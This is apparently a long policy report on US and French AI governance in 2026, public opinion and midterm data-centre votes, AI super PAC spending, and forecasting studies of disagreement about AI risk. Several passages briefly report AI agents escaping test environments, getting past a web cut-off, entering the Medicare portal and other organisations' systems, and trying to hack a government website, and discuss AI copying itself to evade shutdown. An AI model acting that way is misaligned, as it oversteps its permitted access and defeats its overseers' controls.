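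### Four layers of control

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, listed as SpaceX in later White House statements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The table also includes the dates that the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

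| Layer | What the accord asks for | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models do not get into systems in unintended ways | Plan announced by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
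| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors and receive their reports | Companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) quotes him as calling the document "almost like a constitution". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President J. D. Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them.

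Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that top laboratories already had safeguards against misuse before they signed, but that these did not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in had got past a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web. The accord calls for outside audits, which might catch such a failure, and California's SB 53 does not require them. But California can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, and the accord has no such penalty.

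The December dates made the promises easier to check but not binding. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had reported anything. The wording also differs between promises. In The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House says companies "committed" to internal standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting.

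Congress offered no stronger alternative at the time. On the day of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. That week, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The objection stopped the bill without a vote, so it doesn't show whether a majority would have passed it.

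### Three accounts of the same page

Sacks, Amodei and Huang described the accord quite differently, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Sacks, who was advising the president on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. On that reading, the accord had settled who should look after safety. Amodei called it only "a start", which leaves room for the possible law mentioned in the text. Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

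Huang's version is the most useful to people who disagree, because it presents safety as a way to keep building. It also suits Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips if laboratories slowed down but would lose nothing if customers trusted AI more.

Amodei's position is more awkward commercially. Reuters had just reported on a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering, which set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors, so the warning may be partly legal caution. Still, Anthropic used both the cautionary and accelerationist narratives in one document and benefited from both, since the first helped protect it legally and the second appealed to investors.

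### Everything becomes super intelligence

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the new term is preferred in official documents. Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the change applies to websites, reports and policy papers but leaves existing laws unchanged. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) presents the change as the opening of an era.

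Cautionary writers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. In a federal document, the term now also covers systems as simple as a spam filter. Officials who want to discuss the system MIRI fears will need another name for it, as Drexler needed a new name for his goal once "nanotechnology" had come to cover many other kinds of work.

There is no good evidence yet that the renaming has changed what any agency studies, but it could matter more in law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, and Trump asked Congress to adopt the new term. A definition that covers all AI would make it harder to write rules for only the most dangerous systems.

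### Why the agenda changed and the remedy did not

The administration's list of risks grew during the year. In June, the order could cover a model only because of its hacking ability. The September accord added biological and chemical threats, alignment, and unintended access to other people's systems. In October, the task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, says the task force has 120 days for its work, which gives it until about mid-February 2027.

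The timing suggests that capabilities drove the June order and that incidents drove much of the later change. When Trump signed the order, OpenAI's agent had not yet entered the Medicare portal. By late September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Albanese had told Australians about the Medicare breach only days before the accord. Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from two American agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website. The accord's clause on unintended access closely matches these incidents. Trump would have had little reason to sign the accord if he thought loss of control was pure fantasy, so his "hoax" post is a poor guide to the policy.

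Framing probably affected the speed of the response. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all reported incidents by early August, yet the push in Congress that Solender describes came in mid-September, after Coxon resigned. The resignation apparently drew more attention than the earlier incident reports. But it was not the only news that week, because Anthropic disclosed another incident on 10 September.

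The accord's most informative omission is pacing, or limiting how fast anyone develops AI. None of its four layers does this, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had all endorsed the idea and more than a thousand employees had signed a letter about it. If the administration had given AI companies whatever they asked for, we might expect at least a promise to study pacing. The race narrative explains its absence better. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed such cooperation when he announced the accord, and pacing without China looks like surrender to anyone who believes in a race. Company interests could still have played a part. Executives risk little by endorsing a slowdown they know the government won't impose, and Nvidia and Meta had their own reasons to oppose one.

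The task force's three areas also leave out bias, lost jobs and the power of large companies. Interests predict this omission because the executives involved would have had to pay for new duties, and framing predicts it because neither narrative treats those problems as urgent.

France responded to the same fears with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. President Macron's approach relies on international cooperation and includes a way to warn other countries, which might have helped Australia in June. President Trump's approach,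 which now includes dates, asks each company to govern itself.

Despite these differences, both documents are voluntary and rely on outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both within six weeks. The companies' willingness to accept such promises probably explains the resemblance better than either government's narrative does. However, France also had less need for a binding text because European law already regulates powerful models.

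## Does the public respond to these narratives, and do politicians follow?

In September 2026, politicians and executives in Washington argued about whether AI might escape human control. Five weeks after the White House accord, Americans elected a new Congress, and dozens of communities voted on whether to let companies build data centres nearby. In surveys and local votes, people have responded more to what AI might do to their jobs, children and electricity bills than to warnings of human extinction. Politicians have followed public opinion on data centres, but public pressure explains much less of what governments have done about the most powerful models.

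### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People in the present-harms camp often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. The editors of *Nature* agreed in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the complaint as an argument with two premises:

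1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives have also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually downplayed the risks. Companies still respond to present harms that damage their brands. In 2024, Google took an image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. Politicians were also still addressing present harms. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes shortly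 before he vetoed SB 1047.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because people who start to worry about one danger of AI may pay more attention to the others. They accept that some distraction could occur but call the overall claim "largely unsupported".

This seems fair given the evidence they had, most of it from 2024 or earlier. One author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter calling for a pause, but they explain their reasoning clearly enough for readers to check it. Since then, Britain has dropped bias from its AI institute's work, and the European Union has delayed its rules on hiring and credit software while keeping those on powerful models. Both decisions fit the distraction argument, although American pressure and late technical standards could also explain them.

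Their version of the argument is also harder to defend than a simpler one, which would leave out hype and investment and claim only that some money or official time went to catastrophic risks instead of bias. Swoboda and colleagues point out that interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without the competition.

### What frightening headlines do to people's worries

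In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two experiments took place in the United States, and the third was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

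Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. The main sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in the larger third experiment. People still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

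These results make it unlikely that a person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's risks. But participants read the headlines only once, whereas critics complain about years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could express concern about one without giving up concern about another. Hoes qualified the claim in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

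Legislators and funders do have to choose between concerns. A foundation equally worried about bias and biological weapons may have only one grant to give, and a parliamentary committee that spends a month on loss of control has a month less for hiring software. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the cautionary narrative has shifted budgets or bills. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes that researchers usually survey the public, AI experts and policymakers separately. These groups may well respond differently to the same headline.

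### Which risks would people act on?

People can worry about a risk without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method forces people to choose between messages, unlike the separate ratings Hoes and Gilardi used.

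Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is relative, so extinction can come last even if many people care about it. In other polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. The test also recorded only what people found compelling, not whether they later signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw a political solution, often assuming it was up to them to retrain.

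Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who fear a catastrophe themselves. They propose campaigning about jobs and children because they expect public demand for regulation to reduce the larger danger too. This nearly reverses the distraction argument, since people who fear extinction would be drawing attention to present harms. But a legislature could respond to worried parents by restricting chatbots for children while doing nothing about loss of control.

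### Does Congress follow the public?

Trippenbach's plan assumes that politicians respond when the public pays attention to an issue. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested this with tweets from 2017 to 2019. Schiff collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He searched them for words belonging to three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries.

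The public and Congress might both talk more about AI simply because the subject is growing, so Schiff accounted for how each week's number of tweets depends on earlier weeks. He then checked whether Congress tweeted more than expected in the weeks when the public did. With a second method, he tracked the public, Congress and the newspaper together to see whether a jump in one was followed by a rise in another in the following weeks.

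Both methods suggested that the public led Congress. In a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22 per cent. When Congress tweeted more, public tweeting rose by about 2 per cent. The public also seemed to lead Congress on innovation, with a rise of 20 per cent. On ethics the rise was 13 per cent, which could easily have been chance, and on competition there was almost none.

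The share of congressional tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the share among public tweets rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Politicians must have picked up the subject largely from people other than the general public, perhaps advocates, experts or their own staff.

The result for ethics is the weaker half of the study. Members of Congress sent only about two tweets a week on the subject, so Schiff could have missed a modest effect. He also counted safety, bias and inequality together as ethics, so the study can't separate the cautionary narrative from the present-harms narrative. People who used the hashtag before ChatGPT were probably much keener on technology than the average voter. Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of causation, because an outside event could have prompted both groups to tweet.

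### How much did AI matter to voters in 2026?

Few Americans put AI first when they voted in November 2026. In an NBC News poll in October, 3 per cent called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Yet according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a major factor.

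These figures are compatible because they come from different questions. A voter can have only one top issue but any number of major factors. Someone who puts the cost of living first may also blame data centres for a higher electricity bill, and Reason describes electricity prices as voters' main concern about data centres. Buchanan's respondents also placed AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. People may therefore support regulation without basing their vote on it.

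Republican and Democratic voters differed less on data centres than on most subjects. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (16 September 2026) reported that Americans had grown more worried over the previous year about AI's environmental effects. In the CBS News exit polls, large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community.

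Democrats still seem to have had an advantage on the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) puts their lead among battleground voters at 21 points. But a climate campaign group publicised that poll, and voters who had already decided to punish Republicans might have preferred Democrats on almost anything. CBS found that most opponents of data centres voted Democratic, but this is weak evidence that the issue moved votes. When a large majority holds an opinion and one party wins easily, most people with that opinion will usually have voted for that party.

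None of these polls can show whether September's events in Washington changed people's minds. Their questions and respondents differed, and the September poll measured change over a whole year. Most were about data centres, which were not among the accord's four layers of control.

### Forty-one local votes

On 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The day after the election, *Reason* magazine counted two exceptions rather than one.

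| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban on data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Ban on large data centres, or with narrow exceptions | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voters must approve certain projects | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Passed |
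| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Permission to build on particular land | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Defeated, the only result in the industry's favour |

The score exaggerates how far the whole country has turned against data centres. Nine of the 40 results were advisory, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Opponents are also more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already organised. Still, the local results agree with wider polling. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

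The measures mostly concern land, power, water and money. In Grove City, Ohio, for example, Bonatesta reports that voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs more than half a million gallons of water a day. A data centre would need the same approval whether the model it ran was safe or dangerous. Local governments have powers over land and utilities but none over how companies train AI, much as Cambridge could regulate Harvard's biologists only as a matter of public health. Even a voter who feared extinction from AI would therefore have had to express that fear through a vote about zoning.

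Voters' stated reasons suggest that most were worried about local effects. Trapnell lists concerns about water, electricity, noise and land. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses utility costs and pollution, and connects the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers. By contrast, Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, describes a revolt against "tech oligarchs", which is closer to the AI populists' complaint about who owns the technology.

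Feelings about AI probably played some part as well. According to Mills, people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether the centres would increase surveillance. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily thought wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, though he warned against treating worries about bills and water as irrational. The votes are therefore reasonable evidence that people distrust the AI industry, but poor evidence that they support any particular safety law.

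### What did the AI money buy?

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the same election through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another large donor. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks supported Democrats and Republicans.

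Reports of how much "AI money" entered the election differ because they count different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a total of $250 million, most of it from the cryptocurrency industry.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $79m | Spending by AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 House and Senate seats |
| About $170m | Spending by cryptocurrency super PACs |
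| $250m | The two together, rounded |
| About $100m | Backing that Leading the Future announced in 2025, not its spending |

Even the $79 million overstates what the industry spent against regulation, because it includes Public First's money. More than a quarter of the total went to one Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent almost twice as much, about $15 million, supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for regulation itself.

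In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most the industry spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost.

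That pattern suggests a national swing against Republicans more than a reaction to AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. By 5 November they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, while Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber, according to Bonatesta. A Republican who lost with AI money might have lost by more without it. To estimate the money's effect, researchers would need to compare similar candidates with and without it, after allowing for how each district was already likely to vote.

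A super PAC's choice of races can also make it look more successful than it is. White found that Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its claimed success rate of about 92 per cent therefore comes mostly from backing likely winners.

These causes are easy to confuse, as the Ohio Senate race shows. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to stop Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had made opposition to data centres central to his campaign. His victory could be read as a defeat for the industry, a protest against data centres or part of the Democratic wave.

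The national swing wasn't a factor in the June primary, since all the candidates were Democrats. But this was a single race in which both networks spent millions, and it can't show what would have happened without that spending.

### What politicians did about it

At a webinar that Mills describes, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that Governors Greg Abbott, a Republican in Texas, and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat in Pennsylvania, had grown more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Mamo took this as a response to public resistance, though he hadn't seen the governors' private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so changing position didn't guarantee success.

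PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. It is less clear that the issue won them votes, since Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Candidates in harder races might also have been more likely to try such advertisements. Politicians can follow public opinion because they think it will help them, even if it doesn't.

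In Washington, public opinion seems to have had less influence on which risks policymakers put first. The White House accord and its task force deal with hacking, weapons and control of models, but barely cover electricity bills or jobs. Schiff found something similar in the earlier period, when the public seemed to draw Congress's attention to AI in general but not to its ethical problems.

Jobs did best in Trippenbach's test, but politicians responded faster on data centres. This may be partly because remedies are more readily available for data centres, where a council can refuse permission for a building. On jobs, Mamo admitted there was not yet a "robust policy response". He mentioned retraining and possible rules on layoffs caused by AI, but said it would be hard to enforce such rules or to prove that someone had lost a job to automation.

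## Do people who disagree about AI risk move towards each other?

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe have hardly persuaded each other, even after weeks of patient discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested this since 2022 by asking people for their estimates, letting them argue with opponents, and then asking again. Events have changed their views more than discussion has, and some of those who disagree most fiercely want many of the same laws. These before-and-after estimates are better evidence than election results of whether beliefs about AI's dangers are converging, because neighbours who vote together against a data centre may agree about nothing else.

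### Eight weeks of argument

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on threats to humanity, and the others were "superforecasters", who had predicted political events unusually well in earlier contests. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The median AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

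Some readers thought the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worry. Others suspected the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, recommended many of them.

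Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's views. They earned an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

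The sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The arguments probably caused little of this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the way governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, four lowered their estimates and five raised them.

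In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the result. Concerned participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Sceptics knew that the concerned group considered AI alignment an unsolved problem and thought competition made companies careless. But the sceptics left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. The sceptics themselves argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, so each group had assumed that the outcome it expected would happen by default.

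The study was small, and it is weak evidence about people with milder views because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed strongly. But the participants don't seem unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent reported some change, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

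### What news would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might happen by 2030 and matter to the dispute. For each of the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely it was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each person could expect to learn from finding out whether the event happened.

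In their example, someone puts the risk at 20 per cent. She thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and she would raise her risk estimate to 28 per cent if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 15.7 per cent if it doesn't, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, have to average 20. An event that would alarm her can therefore still score badly if she is almost sure it won't happen.

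The table shows the median answers for six of the events. Before considering any of them, the median concerned participant put the risk at 25 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.10 per cent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
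| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% |

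Each group expected to learn most from its own peers. The concerned group expected to become less worried if alignment researchers became much less worried, but the median sceptic expected not to move at all. Sceptics expected to learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people assume that someone whose reasoning they trust must have seen good new evidence. That is sensible for any one person, but it could keep two groups in disagreement for a long time if everyone waits for their own side to move first.

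One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar body would find the dangerous abilities in the first row. Learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The Medicare breach doesn't settle that question, because the agent is not known to have copied itself or resisted being switched off.

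These small numbers don't prove that the sceptics had closed minds. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that they will later put it above 1 per cent, because then their estimate should already be higher.

### When the dispute is about evidence

In *Frame Reflection* (1994), the policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein distinguished disagreements that people can settle by looking at the facts from controversies that they can't. In a stubborn controversy, each side's frame affects which facts it notices, how much weight it gives them and what it would accept as a counterexample, so a new report gives both sides more material for their own case. Schön and Rein still saw hope for such disputes in "frame reflection", in which people examine the assumptions behind their own position and try to see the problem as their opponents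 do. They thought people were most likely to manage this while designing a practical policy together.

Much of the 2023 collaboration fits their account. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments could predict the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both observations are true, and more research on those extinctions would not show which is the better guide to AI.

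A reader who commented on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to use theory, because the historical record can't contain an example of it. On this view, which is less flattering to the sceptics, the two groups might not differ in how they think about other subjects. Another reader replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. The study covered only AI, so its results can't show which reader is right.

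People can also disagree about what a probability should express. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind and that people should report both figures. A sceptic and a worried person could give very different numbers from the same evidence if the sceptic reports only what the evidence firmly supports and the worried person reports what it fails to rule out.

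The dispute over AI differs from many moral controversies because much of it concerns dates, so events can show who was wrong. Both groups in the collaboration thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically useful mental work. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30. They were much further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the concerned group giving a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450.

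### What time has tested so far

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given that a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

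Across all 38 questions, however, the more worried group was only about as accurate as the other, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. People who made better short-term forecasts also held no particular view of the long-term risks. Being right about a mathematics contest in 2025 is therefore poor evidence that someone is right about extinction in 2100. The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030.

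The Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. Its respondents include more than 300 computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute found that experts disagreed widely, but their professions didn't explain the disagreement. Economists were not consistently more doubtful than computer scientists, and people in the AI industry were not consistently more excited.

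Critics found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported a much-quoted result from its LEAP survey as a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that this share is different from the probability of rapid progress. An expert might expect a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" simply because some people always will. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) now reports the result as the question was worded.

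The panel has recorded some convergence. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same people rated AI's likely importance by 2040 twice, nine months apart. They used a ten-point scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. The public's rating barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, and ended up further from those of both groups.

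Developments in AI during those months are a more likely cause than persuasion, since nobody had arranged for these people to argue with each other. The scale also measures importance rather than danger, so a technology that cured every disease and one that caused a disaster could both score 9.

Several of the institute's forecasts already look slow.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | It reached that standard in July 2025 |
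| 60% chance that AI substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set in mathematics, by 2040 | It helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success | A model reached 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed |
| 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU restricts an AI system's first release on safety grounds by 2030 | The export controls of June 2026 came close, but covered models already on release |

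In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 per cent if it was rapid. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be a disagreement about how fast AI will progress, which people can check.

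They disagree less about smaller disasters. The same survey asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who had worried little about extinction, put the chance at 70 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 35 per cent for the public. California's SB 53 uses a similar death toll to define a catastrophe. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction could still support that law because of their own forecast for smaller disasters.

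Yet the most dramatic advances of 2026 were in areas that the two groups of 2023 had thought mattered little to their disagreement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics, and cites the institute's finding that AI agents probably now match skilled human forecasters. In 2023 both groups expected success in mathematics to change their estimates only slightly. A machine that proves theorems could be harmless or lethal depending on its goals and who controls it, and the groups disagreed about those.

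### A joint statement from two rival camps

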